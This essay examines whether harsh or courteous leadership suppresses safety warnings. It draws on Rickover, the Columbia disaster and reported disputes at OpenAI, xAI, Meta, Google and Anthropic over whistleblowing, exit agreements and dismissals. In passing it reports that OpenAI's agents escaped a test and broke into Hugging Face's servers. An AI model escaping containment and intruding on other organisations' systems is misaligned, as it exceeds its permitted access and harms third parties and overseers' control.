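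Rickover believed in blame. In Rickover, in *Doing a Job*, he argued that nobody has really been responsible for a task unless one can identify the individual truly responsible when it goes wrong. In many companies this would teach people to hide their mistakes. It can have the opposite effect if the leader is likely to find out what they hide. In the earlier inequality, a person spoke when p × B, the expected benefit, exceeded q × L, the expected penalty for speaking. Let d be the chance that the leader discovers a hidden problem, and H the penalty for having hidden it. The person now speaks if

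p × B + d × H > q × L

The frightened employee in the earlier table stayed silent because the benefit of speaking up was 3 and the penalty was 4. Suppose an employee caught hiding a problem faces a penalty of 10. If the leader discovers 30% of hidden problems, speaking up is worth 6, counting the penalty it avoids, and the employee speaks. If the leader discovers only 5%, it is worth 3.5 and the employee stays silent. A feared leader therefore needs good ways to check for hidden problems. Rickover had them because he was an engineer who managed his contractors and shipyards in great detail. Nokia's top managers admitted they knew little about software, so they lacked good ways to check.

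The US Naval Institute's *Passing Rickover's Muster* argues that the care Rickover's programme took in selecting and training people also set it apart, and that the famous interview stories have often distorted this. Officers who could not tolerate Rickover either never joined or left. The best-known anecdotes are about his rudeness to applicants, which is different from being rude to an officer who reports a leaking valve.

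### Courteous managers and a damaged wing

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, NASA engineers and managers made three requests for pictures of the wing, but none succeeded. The wing failed when Columbia re-entered the atmosphere 16 days after launch, and all seven astronauts died. The accident board counted at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage, Spaceflight Now reports.

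The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described the attitudes of the shuttle's managers and engineers as "clearly overconfident and often bureaucratic". It did not blame shouting, insults or dismissals. One of its members, Rear Admiral Stephen Turcotte, called the shuttle's workforce "good people" who were "working their hearts out", according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*.

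Foam had been hitting shuttles since the first flight in 1981, after which NASA replaced more than 300 of Columbia's protective tiles. The shuttles had always survived the strikes, so managers came to treat foam as a maintenance problem. They were also under heavy pressure to deliver a part of the space station by a fixed date. When engineers sent one of their requests for pictures outside the usual channel, managers paid more attention to who had authorised it than to why the engineers wanted it. The engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, for which they needed the pictures, even though the normal rule was to require proof that it was safe.

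Engineers also feared speaking up under courteous leaders. They told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that they had not been more vocal because their colleagues and managers might have ridiculed them. This fear arose without a notorious bully and resembles the unspoken rules that Detert and Edmondson found among corporate employees, such as the rule that one needs solid data before speaking up.

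Furniss reports that the board's chairman, Harold Gehman, said before the final report that nobody knew whether pictures would have changed the outcome. In that report, the board judged that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had recognised the damage early in the flight.

### Manner against the treatment of bad news

The clearest cases can be arranged by how leaders spoke to people and by what they did with bad news.

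| | Leaders sought bad news | Leaders punished, ignored or mislaid bad news |
|---|---|---|
| **Harsh manner** | Rickover's naval reactors | OceanGate, Downing Street |
| **Courteous manner** | None of these cases | Columbia |

The Starliner and FDIC cases are not clear examples of abrasive behavior suppressing bad news. People insulted the Starliner dissenters, but NASA followed the dissenters' advice. Nobody has established what happened to bad news about banks at the FDIC.

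How leaders handled bad news matches the outcomes better than how harsh they were. Rickover and Rush could both be harsh, but Rickover's organisation looked for faults. Rush's company, OceanGate, did not, and it had a fatal accident of the kind its staff had warned about. NASA's shuttle managers were far more courteous than Rush, but warnings failed to prevent accidents there too. OceanGate is an imperfect example of harsh leadership, because a polite dismissal letter did as much as any outburst to show staff what happened to people who objected.

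These comparisons do not isolate the effect of either factor. Rickover had the Navy's budget and decades to train people, while Rush was lending his company money to keep it going. With only three or four organisations to compare, almost any difference between them could explain the results.

These exceptions do not prove that a harsh manner is harmless. Bad news can still reach a harsh leader, as it did Rickover, and can get lost under leaders who are not harsh, as in the Columbia case. Both would still be true if harshness doubled the number of concerns that staff withheld in a typical company. Staff seldom know in advance how a leader will react to bad news, so they look for clues, and shouting is an obvious one. A tester who watches an executive humiliate a colleague for asking for another week cannot tell whether that executive, like Rickover, would be even angrier about a hidden fault.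 The executive would have to show this, for example by delaying a release after someone reports a concern and publicly crediting that person.

### Hindsight and missing cases

Official inquiries usually begin after something has gone wrong, so organisations that avoid accidents are seldom investigated, whether their chief executives are harsh or courteous. It is therefore impossible to tell from inquiries alone whether harsh leadership raises the risk of disaster.

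Suppose 1,000 organisations do dangerous work, 50 of them suffer a disaster, and investigators find a harsh leader in 20 of those 50. Whether this suggests a link between harsh leadership and disaster depends on how many of the 1,000 had harsh leaders.

| Organisations with harsh leaders | Disaster rate under harsh leaders | Disaster rate under other leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 20 of 100 (20%) | 30 of 900 (3.3%) |
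| 400 of 1,000 | 20 of 400 (5%) | 30 of 600 (5%) |
| 600 of 1,000 | 20 of 600 (3.3%) | 30 of 400 (7.5%) |

The same 50 inquiries would be consistent with harsh leaders being six times as dangerous, no more dangerous, or less than half as dangerous. Deciding between these possibilities would require a count of the harsh leaders whose organisations avoided disaster. Similarly, the comparison of cases includes no courteous leaders who seek out bad news and act on it, because their organisations give investigators little to investigate. Rickover's case has the reverse problem, since people study him because his programme succeeded and don't write biographies of harsh admirals whose programmes failed quietly.

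Hindsight also makes the warning that mattered look more obvious than it was. OceanGate's maintenance log recorded 60 issues during the Titan's tests in early 2018 and 27 on one deep dive in April 2019. Investigators reading such a log afterwards know which part failed. To judge whether Rush was unreasonable to ignore a given warning, one would need to know how many equally serious warnings were false alarms. Even by that standard, OceanGate acted unreasonably on some points, since the shift in the hull's readings after July 2022 was plain in data it already had. It is much harder to say what a reasonable leader making the Covid decisions would have concluded on 16 March.

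Knowing the outcome probably affects judgements of character too. If the Titan had kept returning safely, people might now call the same contempt for rules bold. Researchers could test this by asking experienced investigators to rate the leaders of two companies, one of which later had an accident. The investigators would see both companies' documents up to the day before the accident, without being told which company had it.

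Witnesses' motives may affect their testimony. People who gave a warning tend to come forward, and those who kept quiet may find it easier to say they were afraid than to admit they noticed nothing. Dismissed employees have a grievance, justified or not. Investigators also miss evidence. The US Coast Guard, for example, could not force foreign citizens to hand over video footage that might have helped. The recording of Lochridge's meeting and the May 2020 review in Downing Street are stronger evidence than most testimony because they were made before anyone knew the outcome.

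## OpenAI from the 2023 board crisis to the 2026 dismissals

The public knows more about the leaders of OpenAI than about those of any other AI developer. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later sued it, obtained sworn testimony from former executives, and many current and former staff have talked to reporters. These executives and staff complain mainly that leaders were dishonest or that critics suffered for speaking out. They rarely describe shouting or belittling.

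### Complaints to the board

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Some of his most senior colleagues had complained about him in private. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, sent other directors roughly seventy pages of internal messages, personnel documents and commentary, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Sutskever put "Lying" first in a list of Altman's alleged habits, and accused him of misrepresenting facts to executives and directors and deceiving them about internal safety procedures.

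The directors already had doubts about Altman. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarises an Atlantic article based on more than 90 interviews, reports that they had found him less than forthcoming on several matters, including a breach of the rules of the Deployment Safety Board, a committee that reviewed models before release. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, a list of cases from an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, describes a Wall Street Journal report that executives had collected dozens of his alleged lies, with screenshots. In one, he allegedly claimed that the legal department had approved the GPT-4 Turbo model, which a company lawyer denied. If that is true, it threatened oversight more directly than an outburst would have, because directors who hear that lawyers have cleared a model have little reason to ask further questions.

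Sutskever, a co-founder who had sat on OpenAI's board, explained his secrecy in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit. He testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had waited until Altman's friends no longer dominated the board. He compiled the evidence after independent directors asked for it. He did not show it to Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear", and he sent it in a form that deleted itself because he feared a leak.

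Other executives seem to have held back for more than one reason. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said in a 2024 podcast interview that two executives had told the board they could not trust him and saw no point in giving him feedback. She also said that staff were afraid of retaliation. A promise of protection would have addressed the staff's fear but not the executives' belief that feedback was pointless.

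*New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) cites the Atlantic's report that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, told staff in 2023 she was not "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI", meaning AI that matches people at most work. In March 2024, Murati told colleagues that she had never approached the board, had only answered directors' questions, and had told them nothing that Altman had not already heard from her. If so, at least one executive could criticise Altman directly and keep her job. The board made her interim chief executive when it dismissed him.

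### Alleged abuse

Accusations of abuse are fewer and vaguer than accusations of dishonesty. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who held senior research and safety posts at OpenAI until 2020, described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse", according to a book by the journalist Karen Hao that Nolan cites. Toner said the two executives who came to the board in 2023 also used the phrase "psychological abuse".

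The phrase could cover anything from screaming at people to misleading them. Sutskever's memo, which became public with his deposition, points towards misleading them. He accused Altman of lying, undermining executives and "pitting his execs against one another". Such conduct can make colleagues miserable even if nobody shouts, and it can also keep them from passing on safety concerns. Two executives who each believe the other is working against them will not readily share an awkward test result. But researchers' measures of abrasive leadership would not cover this conduct unless it came with threats, insults or public blame.

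OpenAI did not respond when Nolan asked for comment. Altman said in March 2024 that he should have handled a conflict with one former director with more grace and care, without admitting to any dishonesty.

The accusers' positions also affect how much weight their claims deserve. The Amodeis went on to found Anthropic, a direct competitor, and Sutskever and Murati later started their own AI companies. Sutskever testified that most of his screenshots came from Murati and that he had accepted some of her claims without checking them with the people involved. He said the experience taught him that first-hand knowledge is important. The seventy pages from one executive may therefore contain less independent evidence than their length suggests.

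### Five days and a review

The board gave staff almost no explanation for dismissing Altman, and they revolted. Sutskever apologised for his part and, as Gizmodo reports, joined 738 colleagues in signing a letter in which they threatened to leave unless Altman returned. The signatories made up roughly 96% of OpenAI's staff of about 770. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had opposed him left the board.

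This is the strongest evidence against the idea that Altman ruled by fear, since people seldom campaign for the return of someone they fear. But it is weaker evidence than a secret ballot would be, because colleagues could see who had signed. The threat to leave also carried little risk, because the letter said that Microsoft had assured all OpenAI staff of jobs. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that employees' equity would be worth millions of dollars if the company continued as a conventional start-up. The letter does not show whether staff liked Altman, feared for their shares, distrusted a board that would not explain itself, or all of these.

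OpenAI then hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, cited these findings in reply to Toner.

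The review does not rule out an effect on safety. A board that cannot trust what its chief executive says has lost its main source of information about the company, including about safety, even if no particular model worries it. OpenAI released only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the alleged deception about safety procedures.

Whether or not the complaints were true, employees could see that directors who acted on them by removing the chief executive lost their seats, and that Sutskever left the company six months later. An engineer deciding whether to bypass Altman and go to the board could reasonably have concluded that doing so would fail, even with seventy pages of evidence.

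### Leaving with one's shares

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and barred them from disclosing that they had made the promise. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned.

For many of them, the shares were most of what they owned. In the starting case of the earlier inequality, the expected benefit of speaking was 3. If the shares are worth 100 on the same scale, a 5% chance of losing them is an expected penalty of 5, so the person stays silent. The threat could have this effect even if the company made it politely and never carried it out.

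Altman replied that he had not known about the provision, that he was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then reported that his signature was on company documents that gave OpenAI the power to do so. The documents are good evidence that the power existed but weak evidence that Altman was lying, since he may have signed them without reading every clause. OpenAI dropped the provision and released most former employees from their promise.

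Some critics thought the damage would outlast the withdrawal. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, argued that the company had kept a way to stop people from selling their shares, at least until July 2025. Inferring employees' feelings from outside the company, Gwern also wrote that staff had lost their psychological safety even if they believed Altman's explanation, since another "rogue lawyer" could always appear.

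The agreements probably silenced former employees more than current ones, because many people learned of the terms only as they were leaving. This still matters for safety, because former employees no longer depend on a manager's goodwill and would otherwise be in the best position to speak publicly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign and expected to give up about 85% of his family's wealth. He kept his shares after OpenAI changed its policy, but he did not know this would happen when he refused.

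Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI, and that the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what staff could publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. These obstacles can arise without an abrasive leader, since a friendly press officer can also keep a finding from the public by repeatedly asking for edits.

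### Aschenbrenner's dismissal and the Right to Warn

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* notes that Aschenbrenner was reportedly an ally of Sutskever. Sutskever's defeat made politics a possible motive for dismissing Aschenbrenner, but he may still have leaked information.

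Aschenbrenner said in June that he had shared a brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive, which he described as normal practice. He had earlier sent the board a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. He said the personnel department reprimanded him for that memo, and the company later told him it was a reason for dismissing him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI replied that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

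If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, his dismissal was a clear case of retaliation for escalating a safety concern to the people with authority over it. But outsiders have only his account of what the company told him and the company's account of its reasons. The shared document also gave OpenAI a ground for dismissal unrelated to the memo. An investigator would want to know whether managers had tolerated similar sharing by people who had never written to the board.

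OpenAI's leaders responded graciously to some critics. Jan Leike, who led the company's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". In *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, Altman thanked Leike and agreed that the company had "a lot more to do", and he and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that they weighed feedback carefully. But Leike had already left by then and could no longer slow a launch.

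On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. VentureBeat reports that eleven were current or former OpenAI staff and two had ties to Google DeepMind. They asked AI developers to accept four principles:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or use equity to punish it;
- to create an anonymous way to take such concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
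- to support a culture of open criticism;
- not to retaliate against staff who go public with confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The signatories wrote that some of them reasonably feared retaliation. Six signed anonymously, including every signatory who still worked at OpenAI. The letter therefore shows that people were willing to speak and what conditions they wanted first.

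Casey Newton of Platformer was sympathetic but found the charges short on detail. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article was that some staff believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. AIWI's summary of the later Wall Street Journal report lends the accusation some support, since it also describes Microsoft testing GPT-4 in India without the safety committee's approval. Newton suggested that the signatories gave few details because their confidentiality agreements still bound them. Another possible explanation is that they had few concrete hazards to report and objected mainly to the company's direction. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was crucial, and it pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff.

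### Tracing leaks with ChatGPT

A hotline helps only people who trust that it is anonymous. In February 2026 The Information, relying on a single anonymous source, reported that OpenAI's security team had built a special version of ChatGPT to find leakers. According to AIWI's account, the team gave it access to the company's internal messages, e-mails and documents, then fed it news articles. The tool compared the articles' wording with the internal material to identify employees who could have seen the same information as the reporters.

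Companies have good reason to look for leaks, particularly when a leaked training method could help a competitor or a hostile government. The same tool would also find an employee who had told the press about a danger. Suppose a company traces 10% of press sources and punishes 80% of those it traces. The chance of a penalty is 8%, and with the starting values used earlier, most people who believe they can make a difference will talk. If the tool raises the traced share to 50%, the chance of a penalty rises to 40%. The expected penalty is then 4, which is more than the expected benefit of 3, so the same people stay quiet.

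These figures are illustrative and concern the press, not managers. In principle, a company that stops leaks could receive more concerns internally because staff would have nowhere else to take them, but only if staff thought managers would act. Employees who know that software can match a newspaper's phrasing with their messages may also wonder whether it could match a hotline report in the same way.

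### Robinson's essay

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at the start of October 2026 and published an essay in The Atlantic calling the company's culture "broken", though he was not referring to bullying.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) describes him as a former leader of transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a detailed Chinese account of his essay, adds that in three and a half years he led the drafting of the company's current rules for dangerous capabilities and oversaw safety reports for twelve major launches.

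Robinson criticized the habit of releasing systems and fixing problems as they appear. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He said he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying or reactors from melting down, and that everyone was too rushed to consider major changes. He wanted AI developers to borrow methods from aviation and nuclear power, and thought the pressure to do so would have to come from outside.

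On this account, staff can raise a concern without fear and their colleagues may agree with it, but the rush to launch leaves nobody enough time to redesign anything. A kinder chief executive who kept the same launch dates would not change that. Robinson's essay is one person's view, however, and the lack of colleagues from older industries could reflect whom he happened to meet.

OpenAI disputed his conclusion. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company made sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, according to iHeart's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models until it had more safeguards. It had also delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's safety standards, according to iHeart's paraphrase of Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety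 systems. Both decisions favoured caution, but they came after the company's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, so it is unclear from them whether a warning from staff would have been enough without a public embarrassment.

### Three dismissals and two accounts

Two days before the essay appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, the newspaper reported that the three had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny notes that the press had reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's departure.

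OpenAI's most serious accident had happened in July 2026, when its agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities, examine internal records of the incident. Korbak was METR's technical contact, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

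OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). One of its research leaders wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has not published the specific violations.

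The researchers replied in an open letter to the company's safety bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking to the press and deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Their individual accounts differ:

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and rules for the investigation were still being written |
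| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company secrets, removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | Opening an executive's e-mail | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, opened the message by accident and reported it within minutes |

Wang's case involved opening an executive's e-mail, not contact with METR. This supports OpenAI's statement that the violations went further than outside contacts. But if Wang reported her own mistake within minutes, her dismissal would discourage colleagues from reporting theirs. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports Wang's interpretation that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders "could be next, without being told why".

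Both accounts could be partly true. The three may have broken rules that managers had let others break, and the company may have enforced those rules because it found these three troublesome. Deciding would require knowing what the written policy said that summer, when the investigation began, and how OpenAI treated colleagues who had shared similar material without pressing for more outside oversight. The researchers say that practice was changing week by week. If the rule was clear, their complaint about fairness would be stronger if nobody had yet enforced it, and the company's case would be stronger if OpenAI had applied it to others.

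Over several years, OpenAI has dismissed at least five researchers who had worked on safety, including Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, for allegedly leaking or mishandling information. These dismissals suggest a campaign against them only if OpenAI dismissed safety staff more often than other staff who took comparable risks with information. Suppose that safety staff make up 5% of a company but do half of its talking to outside researchers. Even if the company punished every careless exchange alike, safety staff would account for half of the resulting dismissals.

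The dismissals can have a chilling effect whichever side is right. Colleagues do not know what the investigation found, so they have to guess which conduct led to them. Some will guess that it was contact with METR, and stop answering METR's questions even when OpenAI wants them answered. The company may have legal and privacy reasons for withholding details about individuals, but it could still publish the rule that everyone must follow from now on, as Korbak and colleagues asked. The research leader wrote that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

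The claim that staff are withholding concerns currently rests on the letter and the three researchers' posts. The researchers are well placed to hear from former colleagues, but they have an obvious stake in whether the claim is true, and neither the letter nor the posts include a count of withheld concerns.

### What a sceptic could answer

The charge that OpenAI's leaders treated people harshly has the least support. Apart from the phrase "psychological abuse", which came without details, the public record describes little such treatment. Korbak said that a security guard took his badge and walked him out, which must have been humiliating, but many technology companies do this whenever they dismiss someone with access to secrets. Nobody has reported anything at OpenAI like the shouting that Nokia's managers described.

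The evidence of dishonesty is more substantial, because several executives complained of it independently of the later safety disputes, and some kept screenshots. It is also contested and partly second-hand, and the outside review did not find that Altman had to be removed. If the complaints are true, they concern what Altman told the board and do not show that lower-level testers were afraid to report faults.

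The exit agreements are the best evidence of retaliation. They tied criticism to a financial penalty in writing, and OpenAI withdrew them, so the evidence doesn't depend on a dismissed employee's memory. Whether the company dismissed people in 2024 and 2026 as retaliation remains disputed.

A sceptic could reply that people at OpenAI often speak up. Seven of the sixteen anonymous disclosures that AIWI profiles concern the company. Two employees e-mailed top executives about security months before the break-ins. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a 2026 petition for slowing the most advanced AI development. In October 2025 Joshua Achiam, a senior employee, publicly criticised the company's subpoenas against nonprofit groups and said that doing so might put his career at risk, but he still worked there months later. Even the three dismissed researchers, who had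 good reason to say the opposite, wrote that until their last week they "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", which is hard to reconcile with years of silence under a frightening chief executive.

These examples show that the silence is not complete, but they do not show how widespread it is, because nobody can count the engineers who decided not to write an e-mail. Many of those who did speak had already resigned, had withheld their names, or had hundreds of colleagues beside them, all of which lower the speaker's risk. Leaks to reporters can even be a sign that internal routes have failed. A tester who sees three odd runs out of forty has no petition to join and no wish to resign over them. OpenAI's public disputes do not show whether that tester would write a plain report to a team lead.

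## The record at xAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic

In most of the best-known cases at xAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic, people with some power to act knew about the danger and the company went ahead anyway. Theories about why employees stay silent can explain why an executive never hears about odd test results, but not why an executive who has heard about them approves the release. Making staff less afraid to speak up would give that executive more warnings but wouldn't change the decision.

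### Sexual images at xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which is also available on X, Musk's social network. In December 2025 X let everyone with an account edit pictures with Grok, and people used it to "undress" real women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimates that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

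For *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation from February 2026, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Two people told them that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Two people also said that these teams struggled to find out which xAI team to contact. xAI's own AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. A few senior leaders shared responsibility for preventing widespread harm, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving.

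The warnings therefore reached managers at X, but perhaps not the people at xAI who could have changed Grok. They had other ways to find out. In June 2025 a post on X about Grok undressing women got more than 27 million views. A former worker on Grok's image generator estimated that the tool complied with about 90% of such requests. That spring xAI had also asked some staff to sign a waiver agreeing to work with sexual material, so the company evidently expected Grok to handle such material.

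Musk and xAI did not answer the newspaper's questions. Musk has said that he knows of no naked images of minors made by Grok, that Grok refuses illegal requests, and that the company immediately fixes any bug that lets users trick it. After the scandal, X announced that it would block edits showing real people in revealing clothing where such edits are illegal, and xAI advertised for more safety staff. The article is unlikely to have caused the French police search that AIWI lists among the consequences of the investigation. The search took place on 3 February, a day after the article appeared, and *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) describes it as part of an inquiry into X's handling of illegal content.

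Former staff mostly describe Musk as demanding. According to Siddiqui and colleagues' sources, he was constantly at the office, sometimes slept there, and promoted a measure of how many seconds users spent talking to Grok. AIWI, summarizing other press reports, mentions working days of 12 to 16 hours and a rule that staff answer messages within 30 minutes. Under Almeida and colleagues' questionnaire, this would be excessive pressure for results, not intimidation. Such pressure could still reduce safety reporting, because someone who has to answer every message within half an hour has little time to investigate an odd result.

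One former employee, quoted in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, said that staff used a company-wide group chat that included Musk to make many decisions about what to release. A concern raised there could reach Musk directly, but the person raising it would be contradicting him in front of the whole company. Another former employee said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety as a form of censorship. If that is true, he had heard the case for more safety work and rejected it on principle.

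Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him in retaliation for complaining repeatedly to supervisors that it was failing to prioritise safety (Bloomberg, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). He says xAI fired him in September 2025, before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety issues. By his account, the concern reached his supervisors, but his dismissal stopped him from taking it further. The timing is suspicious but does not prove the motive. A court would also need to know whether the person who dismissed him knew about the presentation.

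### Chatbots and children at Meta

AIWI describes a 200-page internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to engage children "romantically or sensually". Meta's lawyers, engineers and chief ethicist had approved the rules, which caused a scandal after an anonymous employee disclosed the document and Reuters reported on it in August 2025. Meta confirmed that the document existed and revised it, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies.

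Nobody hid these rules from their reviewers, but the approvals do not show whether any reviewer had doubts. A junior lawyer who disliked the passage on children might have said nothing after seeing that the chief ethicist had approved it.

Court filings provide more direct evidence of objections. In a lawsuit over child safety, the state of New Mexico alleges that Meta's safety staff warned about sexual conversations between chatbots and minors, and that the company rejected their recommendations. Meta has accused the state of choosing documents selectively. Messages from the time are better evidence than memories because the people who wrote them didn't know about the later scandal. But a plaintiff has no reason to file messages in which staff raised a concern and Meta fixed the problem, so the filings cannot show how often the company acted on staff concerns.

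Tijmen Blankevoort, a researcher leaving Meta's AI group, wrote about fear there in a 2025 essay. He linked it to frequent performance reviews and layoffs, which can frighten people even when their own manager is kind. His main worry was the effect on morale and creativity. The essay is evidence that the workplace was fearful, but not that anyone at Meta withheld a safety concern.

### Two disputes and a Pentagon contract at Google

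Timnit Gebru co-led Google's research team on AI ethics until December 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* gives her account, in which her manager approved the paper, executives then blocked its publication, and the company pushed her out. Google said that the paper overlooked relevant research, and that Gebru had offered to resign unless the company met certain conditions, which it declined to meet. AIWI did not ask the companies in its case studies for their versions.

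Gebru and Google disagree about whether she resigned, but by both accounts executives knew about the paper and decided against publishing it. More than 7,000 people signed a letter of protest, and AIWI credits the case with changes to how Google organised its work on AI ethics. Her former colleagues could have concluded that she lost her job for objecting, but also that her objection led to some change.

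In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins at its offices over a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. The company said they had disrupted work, while the organisers said some had been bystanders. The dismissals may have made other staff more cautious about criticising contracts. They are weak evidence about safety reporting, because the protesters objected to a customer rather than a fault in a model, and occupying an office is very different from sending a test result to a team lead.

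A dispute in 2026 shows more clearly how a concern can reach a company's leaders and still fail. Alex Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Turner recounts in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he first campaigned against Google's sales of cloud services to parts of the Department of Homeland Security, after the department's officers had killed at least two people. The campaign grew into an attempt to prevent a military contract that placed no restrictions on how the Pentagon could use Google's AI.

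In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner writes that he drafted 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures, which experts in military and surveillance law praised. He sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive at the time, who passed it to senior policy staff. Google then signed a contract that, according to Turner, had no restrictions against "killer robots or mass AI spying", and Turner resigned.

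Turner repeated his account under subpoena at a New York City Council hearing that October. According to Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, he testified that Google signed while the policy staff were still reviewing his proposal. In his own essay, he had written that the proposal lay "unattended". The two descriptions differ on how seriously the staff took the proposal, but in both, Google signed without waiting for them to finish reviewing it. Turner is the only source for this account, and Google may have had reasons for signing that he did not know about.

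Hassabis sent the proposal to people qualified to assess it, as a good reporting channel requires. Turner writes that senior management had earlier insisted Google would not sign such a deal, and that assurance may have been the bigger obstacle. Employees who believed it had no reason to spend weeks opposing the deal, even if they felt safe doing so.

Turner, who blogs as turntrout, also writes that he "watched powerful ethicists and institutions choose silence". They may have been afraid, thought protest was futile, or disagreed with him about the contract. The theories of silence apply to them only if they shared his concern.

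Resignations are hard to interpret too. In an August 2026 update to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner praises Jeff Dean for leaving Google in line with his 2018 pledge, but acknowledges that no public information connects the departure with the Pentagon contract. That month, Fortune (2026) reported that three current DeepMind employees and one former employee had described simmering tensions at the company. It listed delayed models, departures and the public fight over defence contracts among the causes, so the discontent was not only about leaders ignoring ethical objections.

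### A public warning at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned on X that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that Coxon had been there for four months and gave up his equity. Coxon, who previously worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

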